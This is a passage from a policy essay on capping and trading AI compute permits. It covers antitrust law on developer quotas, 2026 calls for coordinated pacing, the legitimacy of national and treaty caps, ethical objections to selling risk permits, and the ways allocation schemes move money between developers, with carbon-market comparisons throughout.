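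Under this argument, developers could still help run a cap. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says the Trump administration was reportedly considering a watchdog for frontier models that month, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers under the supervision of a federal agency. A similar body could measure compute and keep the register of permits, as long as a public authority set the cap and could overrule the body.

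### Why an agreed quota looks like a cartel

Competition law is also an obstacle to developers setting the cap themselves. A cartel raises prices by restricting what its members sell, and a compute quota can have the same effect. Suppose developers A and B use all their compute to serve customers, each unit of compute yields one unit of service, and the price per unit is \$3 minus one cent for every unit on sale. With 200 units on sale, the price is \$1 and the two companies take in \$200. If they agree to stop at 120, the price rises to \$1.80 and they take in \$216, while spending less on electricity. The agreement would look the same whether their aim was safety or profit.

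Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But some kinds are illegal "per se", meaning that courts condemn them without considering the justification. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) notes that agreements between competitors to limit output are a standard example.

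The legal risk depends on the design. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause work on similar models. If each developer decides on its own, there is no agreement to prosecute. If they sign a contract to pause, a court may well treat it as an output restriction. Separate contracts with a shared auditor carry a risk somewhere in between. Felstead points out that the commitments, verification and penalties that make a pause credible also prove that an agreement exists. A permit market would need all three, and a written limit on how much each company may produce.

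In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence for a restraint on competition. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous work on projects such as bridges and buildings. The Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the statute. The Court accepted that professional standards could be lawful if they promoted competition, but found that the ban on competitive bidding did not.

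Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient with AI, because the potential harm is catastrophic and falls largely on people outside any transaction. But bystanders can also die when a bridge collapses, so AI differs from engineering in degree. The reasoning in *Professional Engineers* also closely fits the argument from answerability, because it means that competitors are not the ones to decide whether competition is too dangerous, even though it may sometimes be.

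European law is even closer to the case of a quota. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and its examples include agreements to limit or control production, technical development or investment. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice considered a plan to cut capacity in the Irish beef industry by about a quarter, in which the remaining processors would pay others to leave. The Court held that the plan's object was to restrict competition, even though the industry had far too much capacity. A developer that buys another's permits under a private cap would be making much the same payment.

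Article 101 allows an exemption for agreements that promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, go no further than necessary, and leave substantial competition in place. The European Commission granted one in 1999 to washing-machine makers who had agreed to stop producing their least efficient models, and counted the environmental benefit. Developers could cite that decision to defend a joint safety standard. A compute quota would be harder to defend, because the washing-machine makers never limited how many machines they sold.

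### The calls for pacing in 2026

Developers and their staff have called for coordination. Felstead reports that by late June 2026, Anthropic had said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. According to the AI Futures Project, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government in a July open letter to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development.

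Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the most influential call for coordination in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September. He proposed that companies first admit outside evaluators, then coordinate among democratic countries, and eventually bring in the rest of the world. Holland & Knight report that coordination between companies could include limits on training compute, which would be close to a quota. Amodei recognised the legal problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the proposal within hours.

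Six days later, four paying subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They claim that the companies had agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. These are allegations, and public statements of support are weak evidence of a binding deal, especially when the original essay asked for permission first. But the lawsuit shows that even talk of coordination can quickly lead to court.

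Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, because the combination could protect them from new rivals. *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, in The Indian Express, reports that he was giving his personal opinion. It also quotes Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, who objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules under an antitrust waiver. Ferguson's concern is competition and Gomez's is closer to accountability, but either would apply to a compute cap set by the companies themselves.

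Other officials thought existing law left enough room for safety work. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited AI companies to bring him their concerns, and his department was reportedly considering guidance. He alluded to a 2014 policy statement that lets companies share information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* argues that this precedent covers model vulnerabilities and incident reports much better than the pace of development. Companies can warn one another about an attack and still compete on everything they sell, but they can't if they agree on how much compute to use.

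The legal position had changed little by the start of December. The government had withdrawn its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors at the end of the Biden administration (ITIF, *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission*, 2026). A consultation on replacing them closed on 21 May (Justice Department, *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment*, 2026), but no replacement appears to have followed. In October, Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reported that AI companies had asked for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Congress was discussing a much narrower one. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* describes a proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff to let companies share information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control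 over AI systems, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Lawmakers had reportedly added it to the annual defence bill. As described, the proposal would not allow companies to set a quota.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts about a coordinated slowdown. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but thought agency guidance would help. One expert argued that *Professional Engineers* may forbid agencies to weigh safety against harm to competition. Guidance would only cover when the agencies themselves intend to sue. Courts may find it persuasive, but private plaintiffs and state governments could still sue, so a developer that relied on it to join a permit market would be taking a large legal risk.

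### A national legislature

A statute would remove most of this antitrust risk. If Congress ordered developers to stay within a cap, they would be complying with a binding mandate, which Felstead notes is not a conspiracy. The statute would not protect developers who rigged the permit market. It would also leave the choice of cap to legislators, whom voters can remove. An exemption would let developers choose the cap without legal penalty, while leaving them no more accountable than before.

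A legislature could decide which risks justify a limit and how much risk is acceptable, then leave an agency to set the cap in units of compute and adjust it as technology changes. The agency would have to publish its reasons and defend them in court. But if the statute merely told the agency to approve whatever cap developers agreed on, the public would have no more control than under a private deal.

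Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a framework under which AI companies would need a public charter, renewed every ten years, and Congress itself would decide on the charter of any company valued at \$1 billion or more. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the framework is not yet a bill and doesn't define an AI company. A charter is a licence for a whole company, and Congress could attach a compute quota to it. But voting on individual companies would be more openly political than setting a general cap, and would invite each company to lobby for itself.

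Congress has so far done much less than this. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, and that the White House and leading AI executives signed a voluntary accord instead. The Democrats then won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had heavily influenced their choice. That gives the next Congress some claim to act on AI, but not a mandate for any particular cap, since voters may have been thinking of electricity bills or jobs.

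A national cap also raises the worry that foreign rivals will catch up. The AI Futures Project answers that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have less capable American models to copy or steal. This would help only while Chinese developers depended on American work, and it doesn't address the position of foreigners whom American developers put at risk. They can't vote for Congress, so on a strict reading of the argument from answerability, a legislature may license risk only to its own citizens. States already impose some risks across borders, such as those from air pollution and nuclear power stations near a frontier, but they also negotiate with their neighbours about them. This suggests that a national cap should be a first step towards a treaty.

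### Countries without frontier developers

A treaty would represent more of the people at risk, depending on which countries joined. If the United States and China set the cap alone, nearly four-fifths of the world's population would have no representative, and Chinese citizens would be represented by a government they can't vote out.

Countries without frontier developers have nothing to trade away in such a negotiation, but they have a claim to a say because they are as exposed to the risk as anyone. Deciding how much of a say to give them is harder. A veto for every country would let any one of them block a cap and leave all the others with more risk. One vote per country would give a small island state the same weight as India, and votes by population would favour the largest states. Buchanan and Keohane's standards suggest a minimum that avoids these problems, though it falls far short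 of equal power: access to the evidence behind the cap, a right to challenge it before a body that the two largest powers don't control, and regular chances to renegotiate.

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement led by the United States and China, says little about such procedures. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay by a critic of the project, points to a passage in which the two presidents settle a dispute over a new training method by threatening and yelling at each other. In the scenario, a practice is banned when most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe. The critic replies that an agreement is meant to replace clout with rules, as the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system is supposed to do. The critic also doubts that either power would let other countries cast the deciding vote.

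One of Plan A's authors, writing for the AI Futures Project, answered that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. The author added that open research and a mutual ability to destroy data centres would improve on the present situation even if governments had to muddle through each dispute. That may be true, but it defends the plan only by its results. A country with no clout would have little reason to regard the resulting cap as legitimate, even if it was glad that a cap existed.

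Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that the United States and China would consent to a deal. The concessions that would attract China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington would find hardest to accept. Beijing would see a deal that preserved America's lead as containment. Even if China's leaders understood the danger, they might still prefer weaker AI under their own control. An American president also could not deliver the deal alone, because Congress controls legislation and spending, courts hear constitutional claims, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent.

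Friedman also complains that Plan A treats other countries as convenient sites. It would put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where they would be easy to destroy if the agreement failed. The agreement would therefore create a risk for Canada and Mongolia. Most countries lack the bargaining power that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have through the chip industry.

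These objections are partly about feasibility, and an unlikely treaty could still be legitimate if governments signed it. But the lack of consent also affects legitimacy. A president who imposed the cap without Congress would weaken its authority over American developers, and the next president could abandon it. Friedman would start with narrow obligations and limited inspections, backed by outside dispute resolution, withdrawal periods and domestic laws that could survive a change of leader. This approach would give legislatures and smaller countries more chances to object before a global cap took effect. It would also take longer, which is a serious drawback if the people who want to pace AI are right that time is short.

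## Is it wrong in itself to sell a right to impose risk?

Some people would object to the government selling permits even if a legislature set the cap, explained it in public and could be voted out, because they think it is wrong for anyone to sell permission to do harm. Philosophers developed this objection against pollution permits, and most of the debate is still about carbon dioxide.

### The case against pollution permits

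The political philosopher Robert Goodin (1994), in *Selling Environmental Indulgences*, compared pollution permits with the pardons that the medieval Church sold to wealthy sinners to reduce their punishment after death. The Church had no right to sell God's forgiveness, and Goodin thinks governments have no more right to sell nature. Dirix, Peeters and Sterckx (2016), in *Emissions trading ethics*, give a detailed account of his argument, which in outline is:

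1. Nobody may sell what they do not own.
2. No government or company owns the atmosphere's capacity to absorb pollution. Governments are its stewards, on behalf of everyone who will need it.
3. A pollution permit sells part of that capacity.
4. So no government may sell pollution permits.

This argument applies to more than trading. It would also rule out auctioning permits that buyers could never resell, and according to *Market Based Solutions*, Goodin described green taxes too as "selling rights to destroy nature".

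Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, made two further objections, one of which concerns the stigma attached to a fine. A city fines people for dropping litter because it disapproves of littering, but it charges them for parking only because space is scarce. Someone who treats the litter fine as the price of dropping a can has misunderstood the fine.

1. A fine expresses disapproval, and a fee is only a price.
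2. Polluting to excess deserves disapproval.
3. A tradable permit lets anyone who can afford it pollute to excess for a fee.
4. So a tradable permit removes disapproval that the conduct deserves.

Critics who take this view complain that permits make pollution "just another cost of doing business", as *Does Paying to Pollute Make Pollution Seem Less Bad* puts it. Experiments can test whether prices weaken people's moral motives. But the critics' argument doesn't depend on the results, since a fee could misrepresent the conduct even if it didn't change anyone's behavior.

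Sandel's other objection is that people who buy their way out of a burden no longer share it:

1. Some burdens are duties that each member of a community owes to the others in person.
2. Paying somebody else to carry such a burden does not discharge the duty.
3. Cutting emissions is one of these burdens.
4. So nobody may buy their way out of cutting emissions.

A rich country that pays a poor one to cut emissions may reduce the global total by as much as it promised. Sandel objects that the rich country hasn't done its own part, and that global cooperation may depend on every country being seen to make a sacrifice.

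### Buying out of the draft

The American Civil War is a hard case for anyone who finds the objection about shared sacrifice unconvincing. Congress introduced conscription for the Union army in March 1863, and a drafted man could avoid service by hiring a substitute or paying a fee of \$300, according to Congressional Digest's *Draft Timeline* (2004). Sandel notes in his 1998 lectures, *What Money Can't Buy*, that this was about a year's wages for a labourer. Of the 88,170 men found liable to serve in the first draft, 52,288 paid the fee, 26,002 sent substitutes, and only 9,880, or 11 per cent, had to serve in person.

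Hiring a substitute has all the advantages that economists claim for permits. The man who stayed at home and the substitute he paid both preferred the deal, and the army still got its soldier. Yet many people hated the arrangement, and riots broke out in working-class parts of New York. Congressman Thaddeus Stevens, who had voted for the law, called it "a rich man's bill", according to Civil War Months' *Liable to Perform Military Duty* (2023).

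Stevens's complaint was about wealth, and so was Abraham Lincoln's answer. Lincoln argued that the fee helped the poor, because nobody would pay a substitute much more than \$300 when he could pay the government \$300 instead. Perri agrees in *The Economics of US Civil War Conscription* that the fee held down the price of substitutes. But even the lower price was more than most men could afford, and Congress repealed the fee in 1864.

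A fee of one year's income for everyone would largely solve the problem of unequal wealth, but Sandel thinks another objection would remain. A fairer distribution of wealth can meet what he calls the objection from coercion, but not the objection from corruption, which is that military service is part of being a citizen and selling it degrades it. He quotes Rousseau's warning that a state is close to its fall when its citizens would "rather serve with their money than with their persons".

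Sandel accepts that, on this view, a volunteer army offends the same ideal, because most citizens pay taxes and let others do the fighting. Many people who condemn the Civil War exemption are content with a volunteer army, so they need a reason to treat the two differently. They could say that military service became a personal duty only when the state drew a man's name. A permit scheme can avoid creating that kind of duty by setting a total for the whole industry and requiring each company to hold permits for what it uses. A company that buys permits is then complying with the law. The objection about shared sacrifice is therefore strongest where people have a personal duty before any scheme exists.

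The two ways out of the draft correspond to two designs for a permit market. Buying a permit is like hiring a substitute, because somebody else must cut back by the same amount. Some schemes also protect companies from very high permit prices by letting them pay a fixed charge for any use above their permits. That is like paying the \$300, which brought the government money but no soldier. Lincoln's defence of the fee would apply to such a charge, but if companies could exceed a compute cap for a fixed price, the cap would no longer limit total compute.

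In one respect, buying permits for a dangerous AI system is worse than hiring a substitute. The substitute agreed to face the danger and was paid for it, while a dangerous training run imposes risk on millions of people who took no part in the sale and received nothing.

### Replies from the defenders of carbon markets

Caney and Hepburn (2011), in *Carbon trading*, rejected all the ethical objections they examined except those about distributive justice, which concern who bears the costs and who receives the permits. *The Morality of Market Mechanisms to Control Pollution* goes further by also rejecting the complaint that selling permits unfairly favours the rich.

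Caney and Hepburn answer Goodin by distinguishing a right to use something from ownership of it. A fishing licence lets someone take a limited catch without owning the lake. Similarly, a carbon permit lets a company use some of the atmosphere's absorptive capacity for a limited time. If that capacity belongs to all humanity, it seems reasonable to charge those who use it and spend the money for everyone's benefit. A falling cap also protects the atmosphere, as a steward should.

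A related worry is that permits put a price on something priceless. Caney and Hepburn reply that the price is for use, just as the entry fee to an ancient forest is for visiting it and doesn't measure what the forest is worth. A hiker can gladly pay the fee because she thinks the forest is priceless and wants it protected.

They answer the stigma objection by arguing that emitting carbon dioxide is not wrong in itself. If one person emits a tonne more and another a tonne less, nobody has done anything wrong, as long as both can meet their basic needs. On this view a fee is appropriate, because there is no wrongdoing to punish.

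Dirix and colleagues also defend emissions trading, but they are less satisfied with this answer. They agree with Sandel that excessive pollution deserves disapproval, and they suggest showing it through a tax that rises as a polluter buys more permits. The two developers from the earlier example show how this might work for compute. Developer B has 60 permits, wants 40 more, and loses 3 for every unit of compute it gives up. If permits cost 2 each and the tax on the $n$th extra permit is $n/20$, B will buy until

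$$2 + \frac{n}{20} = 3,$$

which gives $n = 20$. B ends up with 80 permits instead of 100. But if each unit were worth 5 to B, it would buy all 40, because even the last would cost only 4 including tax. A rising tax discourages moderately keen buyers, while the developer most determined to do a very large run pays the tax and goes ahead.

Dirix and colleagues also argue that polluters who care about the environment will see the price as a fine anyway, while those who don't care have no sense of shame to lose. This leaves out polluters who care somewhat. It also leaves out employees, customers and journalists, who can shame a company that feels no shame itself. A company with a valid permit can answer these critics by pointing to the permit.

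Caney answers Sandel's objection about shared sacrifice by separating what people have a right to do from how they ought to behave. A person might have every right to buy a permit and still be selfish to use it, so the objection could justify criticizing the buyer without showing that the market is unjust. Dirix and colleagues add that governments should impose permits "upstream", on producers instead of households. Companies are not citizens bound together by a scheme of common sacrifice, so a company that buys a permit does not let its fellow citizens down.

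A compute market would already be upstream in this sense, because its participants would be developers. But the reply is weaker for developers than for power stations. Several frontier developers say they exist partly to make AI safe, and the calls for pacing in 2026 depended on each company believing its rivals would slow down too. A developer willing to slow down has less reason to do so if a rival can buy permits instead, even if the company that sold them slows down by the same amount.

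### Aldred's defence of the objections

The economist Jonathan Aldred has defended the objections against Caney. He argues that a steward should not weigh environmental damage against other benefits. Someone who looks after a forest for future generations doesn't fell part of it whenever the timber would fetch a good price. Aldred also denies that trading is a neutral tool for reaching a goal chosen on other grounds, because markets affect how people value what they trade. He thinks upstream permits only hide the problem, since companies pass the cost on and consumers buy permits indirectly through higher prices. The very rich would hardly change their behaviour at any price that governments could realistically set.

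*The Ethics of Pollution Pricing* (Heutel and Kelleher, 2024) helps with the first two points by distinguishing two uses of prices. Regulators can use prices to choose how much pollution to allow, by weighing costs against benefits, or merely to enforce a limit that somebody has already chosen. A steward could set a strict cap on scientific and moral grounds and then let companies trade under it. That would answer much of Aldred's complaint about balancing, although he would still worry that pricing changes how people think about the limit.

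His point about the rich is harder to answer, because it would hold even under a perfectly enforced cap. For carbon, the practical damage is small, because there are few very rich people and someone else's cuts make up for their emissions. The equivalent for AI would be a developer so rich that no permit price affects its plans, and its share of the danger might not be small.

The academic literature leans towards the defenders, with one large exception. Magnetti, Dominioni and Gordijn (2024), in *Ethics of carbon pricing*, reviewed 210 sources:

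| | In favour | Against | In favour on conditions | No stated position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon taxes | 65 | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| Emissions trading | 61 | 26 | 19 | 17 |
| Offsetting | 9 | 34 | 21 | 13 |

They conclude that careful design can resolve many of the objections to taxes and trading, but that the literature offers no solid ethical defence of offsetting, in which a polluter pays for a reduction somewhere else. The numbers show how opinion divides among people who write about carbon pricing, not which side is right. The lack of a solid defence of offsetting is still a warning for safety credits, which rest on the same idea.

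Magnetti and colleagues also report an argument that is important for AI. Caney, Hepburn and others answer the charge that permits sell a right to pollute by distinguishing greenhouse gases from litter and toxic waste. Nobody has a right to dump toxic waste, and the law aims to prevent all such dumping. Climate policy aims only to keep total emissions at a level the atmosphere can absorb. This defence of carbon markets therefore depends on the properties of carbon dioxide, and its proponents would apparently not extend it to toxic dumping.

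### How a training run differs from a tonne of carbon

**Trading compute permits can change the total risk even if the number of permits stays the same.** This is because the harm from a unit of compute depends on who uses it. It doesn't matter who holds carbon permits, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted. Suppose developers A and B have 60 compute permits each, and each unit of compute carries 1 unit of risk when A uses it but 3 when B does, because B is careless. Total risk is 240. If A sells 40 permits to B, total risk rises by a third, to 320. If A were the careless one, the same sale would cut total risk from 240 to 160.

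A permit market selects the buyer by willingness to pay, and careless developers may bid more because they ignore the danger to other people and spend less on precautions that would make a run slower or less profitable. Heutel and Kelleher's distinction is also less clear for compute than for carbon. Under a carbon cap, the authority chooses the amount of harm and trading determines only who causes it. But each sale of compute quota can change the amount of harm, so trading partly determines how much risk the public will face.

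Carbon trading can also affect where harm falls, because power stations and factories emit other pollutants along with carbon dioxide, and these mostly harm people nearby. Critics say trading lets the dirtiest plants keep running in poor neighbourhoods. Several studies that Magnetti and colleagues cite found smaller effects than the critics had predicted, but some authors would still restrict trading in areas where it concentrates pollution. So even in carbon markets, there is a case for limiting sales when the location of the harm matters.

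No single tonne of emissions determines whether the climate is safe or ruined, so it is reasonable to control the total and leave individual emitters alone. But a single AI system might cause a catastrophe. If only a run of more than 80 units could produce such a system, A's sale of 40 permits to B would again allow B to build one.

Nobody knows whether there is such a threshold or where it lies, but the possibility undermines the reply that one participant's restraint cancels another's extra harm. If A gives up 40 units of harmless computing, that does nothing to protect the people B endangers. A spoof website called Cheatneutral made the same point about offsets by inviting unfaithful partners to pay somebody else to be faithful. A betrayal wrongs a particular person, and a stranger's fidelity does not help them. People endangered by a reckless training run have a similar complaint when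 another developer's restraint is offered as compensation.

The AI Futures Project's illustrative limit on existential risk is 1 per cent a month for each company. Over a year, one company could stay within that limit and still impose a risk of up to about 11 per cent on everyone alive. Imposing that much risk is much closer to dumping toxic waste than to emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide.

**Some carbon emissions are unavoidable.** People emit carbon dioxide when they breathe, and most still depend on fossil fuels for food and heating. An immediate ban on emissions would kill people, so governments have to allow some and decide who may cause them. By contrast, a government could forbid training runs above a certain size without depriving anyone of what they need to live.

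Such a ban could still do a lot of harm, for example by delaying new medicines or leaving a country weaker than a rival that kept going. These are reasons to accept some risk, and governments do accept avoidable risks, such as those from airliners and nuclear reactors. But defenders of carbon markets can argue that some pollution has to be allowed, while defenders of dangerous AI development can argue at most that it is worth the risk. That has to be shown for the particular system and developer. Reactor licences work this way in the United States, where an operator can't transfer its licence without the regulator's consent, however much a buyer offers.

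The idea of a temporary right to use something also fits AI badly. It already fits carbon dioxide imperfectly, since a permit may last a year but the gas stays in the atmosphere far longer. A permit for a training run would expire too, but the developer would keep the model, and thieves might copy it. And nothing in nature absorbs catastrophic risk and then recovers before the next run.

### Ordinary use and dangerous development

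These differences count against selling permits for dangerous development, meaning training or research that could produce a system capable of causing a catastrophe. They hardly matter for ordinary uses of compute, such as answering customers' questions, checking bank payments for fraud and reading hospital scans.

| | Carbon dioxide | Ordinary use of compute | Dangerous development |
|---|---|---|---|
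| Is the harm the same whoever causes it? | Yes | Roughly, if the concern is energy use | No |
| Does each participant add only a little? | Yes | Usually | No, one run could be enough |
| Is some of it unavoidable? | Yes | Largely, once hospitals and banks depend on it | No |

The replies to Goodin and Sandel are about as strong for ordinary AI use as they are for carbon trading. Bornstein and Bedi's scheme for inference aims to save energy, and which company runs a given query matters little for that purpose. Running a query isn't shameful, so a fee doesn't conceal any wrong. Someone persuaded by Aldred will still object, but no more than they would to a carbon market.

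Goodin's argument is closer to right about dangerous development, although its first premise is too strong. Governments license drivers without owning the safety of pedestrians. They need a mandate that matches the size of the risk, and raising money from a sale does not extend that mandate.

Sandel's stigma objection is also stronger here. If a training run is too dangerous, the authority should forbid it. Charging a high price instead would wrongly imply that the developer may go ahead if it can pay. Christoph's risk multiplier is open to this criticism, because it charges more for reckless conduct, some of which should be prohibited. A simpler objection replaces the one about shared sacrifice: people have a duty not to endanger others recklessly, with or without a permit scheme, and they can't fulfil it by paying someone else to be careful.

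None of this rules out all trade among developers that do dangerous work. An authority could first approve each developer and each large run on safety grounds, and make those approvals impossible to sell. Approved developers could then trade permits for the amount of compute they use. If they were about equally careful, and no purchase let a developer exceed its approved run size, these sales would be much more like sales of carbon permits. Plan A similarly lets companies trade permits to build machines but doesn't let them buy permission to exceed the ceiling on capability.

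The two kinds of permit would have to be defined by the purpose of the computing, because the same chips can do both jobs. Separating training from inference would not be enough, because a developer might run thousands of copies of a finished model to do AI research, which is technically inference but could be among the most dangerous uses. Permits for serving customers should therefore not cover such research. Otherwise, a developer that had failed its safety review could buy a rival's spare customer permits and continue its research.

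## Sharing out the permits fairly

After an authority has set a cap and decided which uses of compute companies may trade, the next choice is who receives the permits first. A lot of money depends on this choice. In a competitive market it has almost no effect on who ends up using the compute, but a market with only a handful of developers may not be competitive.

### Three developers and 80 permits

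Suppose developers A, B and C used 60, 30 and 10 units of compute last year, and the authority sets a cap of 80. The 80 permits trade at \$1 million each, so together they are worth \$80 million.

The authority could auction the permits, or give them out free based on past use (grandfathering) or output (benchmarking). Under benchmarking at a standard rate of 0.8 permits per unit, developers that produced 40, 40 and 20 units of output would receive 32, 32 and 16 permits. The authority could also divide the permits equally among countries or people, and let each government sell its share.

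| Value received, in \$ million | A | B | C | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Grandfathering | 48 | 24 | 8 | 0 |
| Benchmarking | 32 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Equal shares by country or population | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

The main argument for an auction is that the \$80 million exists only because a public authority made compute scarce, so the public should have it. An auction also fits the principle that people who impose a cost on others should pay for it. It gives no developer an advantage based on the past, and it rewards any developer that finds a way to need fewer permits. But developers have to pay before they earn anything from the compute, which is much easier for a company with large cash reserves than for a start-up.

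Grandfathering is best for A. Its defenders appeal to reliance, arguing that A built its data centres when no cap existed and that it would be harsh to charge it a lot for something that used to be free. This is a fair argument for a transition period but a weak one for giving A free permits permanently, since investors in any industry take the risk that the law will change. Grandfathering also rewards heavy past use, so if the cap exists because large-scale AI development is dangerous, the developer that did most to create the danger gets the most money.

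Benchmarking gives companies the same number of permits per unit of output. C, the most efficient of the three, receives 16 permits although it used only 10 units of compute. The method rewards efficiency, but it also rewards producing more. If the authority measures output in compute, as in Bornstein and Bedi's formula, this defeats the purpose because companies earn more permits by using more compute.

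Equal shares rest on the idea that everyone exposed to the risk has the same claim on the permits' value. They don't reward any use of compute. But dividing by country can give very different results from dividing by population, and the choice matters a great deal to small states.

### A rush to use compute

Grandfathering is especially risky if the authority announces it in advance. Suppose it says in January that it will share out next year's 80 permits in proportion to this year's use. If A raises its use from 60 to 90 while B and C carry on as before, A will receive

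$$80 \times \frac{90}{130} \approx 55.4$$

permits instead of 48. The extra 7.4 permits are worth \$7.4 million, and they come entirely from B and C.

B and C can see this too. If all three increase their use by half, to 90, 45 and 15, they still receive 48, 24 and 8 permits, but total compute has risen from 100 to 150 in the year before a policy meant to reduce it.

The temptation is strongest for the smallest developer. Starting from 60, 30 and 10, one more unit of compute earns A about 0.32 permits and C about 0.72, because A already has most of the total and so has less left to gain. If the authority used the same base year for ten years of permits, the rewards would be about ten times as large, or \$3.2 million per unit for A and \$7.2 million for C, which would make it profitable to run a data centre on pointless work.

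The authority can prevent the rush by choosing a base period that ended before anyone expected the policy. That may be hard. Proposals for compute caps have been public for years, so developers may already have some reason to build up a record of heavy use. Older records may also be unreliable.

### When the first allocation only moves money

In 1972 the economist David Montgomery proved that, under ideal conditions, a permit market reaches the same final result no matter who receives the permits initially. Hahn and Stavins call this the independence property in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance* (2012).

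The reason is the same as in Bornstein and Bedi's second theorem: a company that uses a permit loses the chance to sell it, even if it got the permit free. So if giving up $q$ units costs developer $i$ an amount $C_i(q)$, it cuts back until losing one more unit would cost it the permit price $p$, however many permits it started with:

$$C_i'(q) = p.$$

Suppose that after giving up $q$ units, losing one more costs A $q/10$ million dollars, B $q/6$ and C $q/4$. At a permit price of \$1 million, A gives up 10 units, B gives up 6 and C gives up 4, for the required total of 20. This leaves A using 50 units, B 24 and C 6. Under grandfathering, A buys 2 permits from C to reach this result. Under benchmarking, A buys 8 from B and 10 from C. In an auction, each developer buys the permits it needs.

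Hahn and Stavins point out that once the government has set the cap, the legislature can hand out permits to win support for the scheme without weakening the cap or raising its total cost. But this also makes favouritism easy. If the legislature gives all 80 permits to a well-connected company, the cap still holds and the market still works, but the public loses \$80 million.

The result requires that nobody is large enough to move the price, that trading costs nothing, and that the number of free permits a company gets doesn't depend on what it does now. Companies must also be able to borrow, because C might have a project worth \$10 million and still fail to raise the money for permits in time. Even if the first allocation only determines who is rich, that matters in AI because A could spend its \$48 million on more researchers, or on lobbying for a looser cap next year.

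### Windfalls in Europe

The European Union's carbon market began in 2005 with free permits for almost every participant. Christoph recalls that governments issued too many and the price crashed. The oversupply continued into the next trading period. Carbon Pulse's *EU industry got €24bn windfall from the EU ETS* reports that industry made €8 billion between 2008 and 2012 from surplus permits it was able to sell. In 2013 the EU switched to benchmarks.

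Surplus permits were only part of the windfall. CE Delft's *Additional profits of sectors and firms from the EU ETS*, a study by a Dutch consultancy, estimates that 15 industrial sectors in 19 countries gained between €30 billion and more than €50 billion from 2008 to 2019. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, gives a slightly lower range for the study, €26 billion to €46 billion. Carbon Market Watch's *The Phantom Leakage* (2021), by a group that campaigns against free permits, breaks down the higher estimates for the four biggest winners:

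| € billion, 2008–2019 | Surplus permits | Cheap foreign offsets | Higher prices to customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron and steel | −0.71 | 0.85 | 16.00 | 16.1 |
| Refineries | −1.80 | 0.63 | 12.46 | 11.3 |
| Cement | 3.00 | 0.61 | 6.63 | 10.3 |
| Petrochemicals | 0.60 | 0.32 | 4.01 | 5.0 |

Steelmakers and refineries made the largest windfall profits, even though they lost money on the permits themselves. CE Delft (2021) found that most of the extra profit came from passing the cost of permits on to customers. A steelmaker that uses a free permit gives up the money it could have made by selling it, so it charges customers as if it had bought the permit. Power companies did the same. *CO2 cost pass through and windfall profits in the power sector* estimates that they passed on 40 to 100 per cent of the cost of permits, or €3 to €18 per megawatt-hour, although they had received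 nearly all of them free.

These estimates depend heavily on how much of the cost companies passed on, which researchers have to infer from prices. But they are evidence against the idea that free permits protect customers. If C received 16 free permits, it could still raise its subscription prices. An auction would probably lead to similar prices, but the public would get the money. Giving a company more free permits as its current output grows does hold prices down, but only because this also rewards the company for using more compute.

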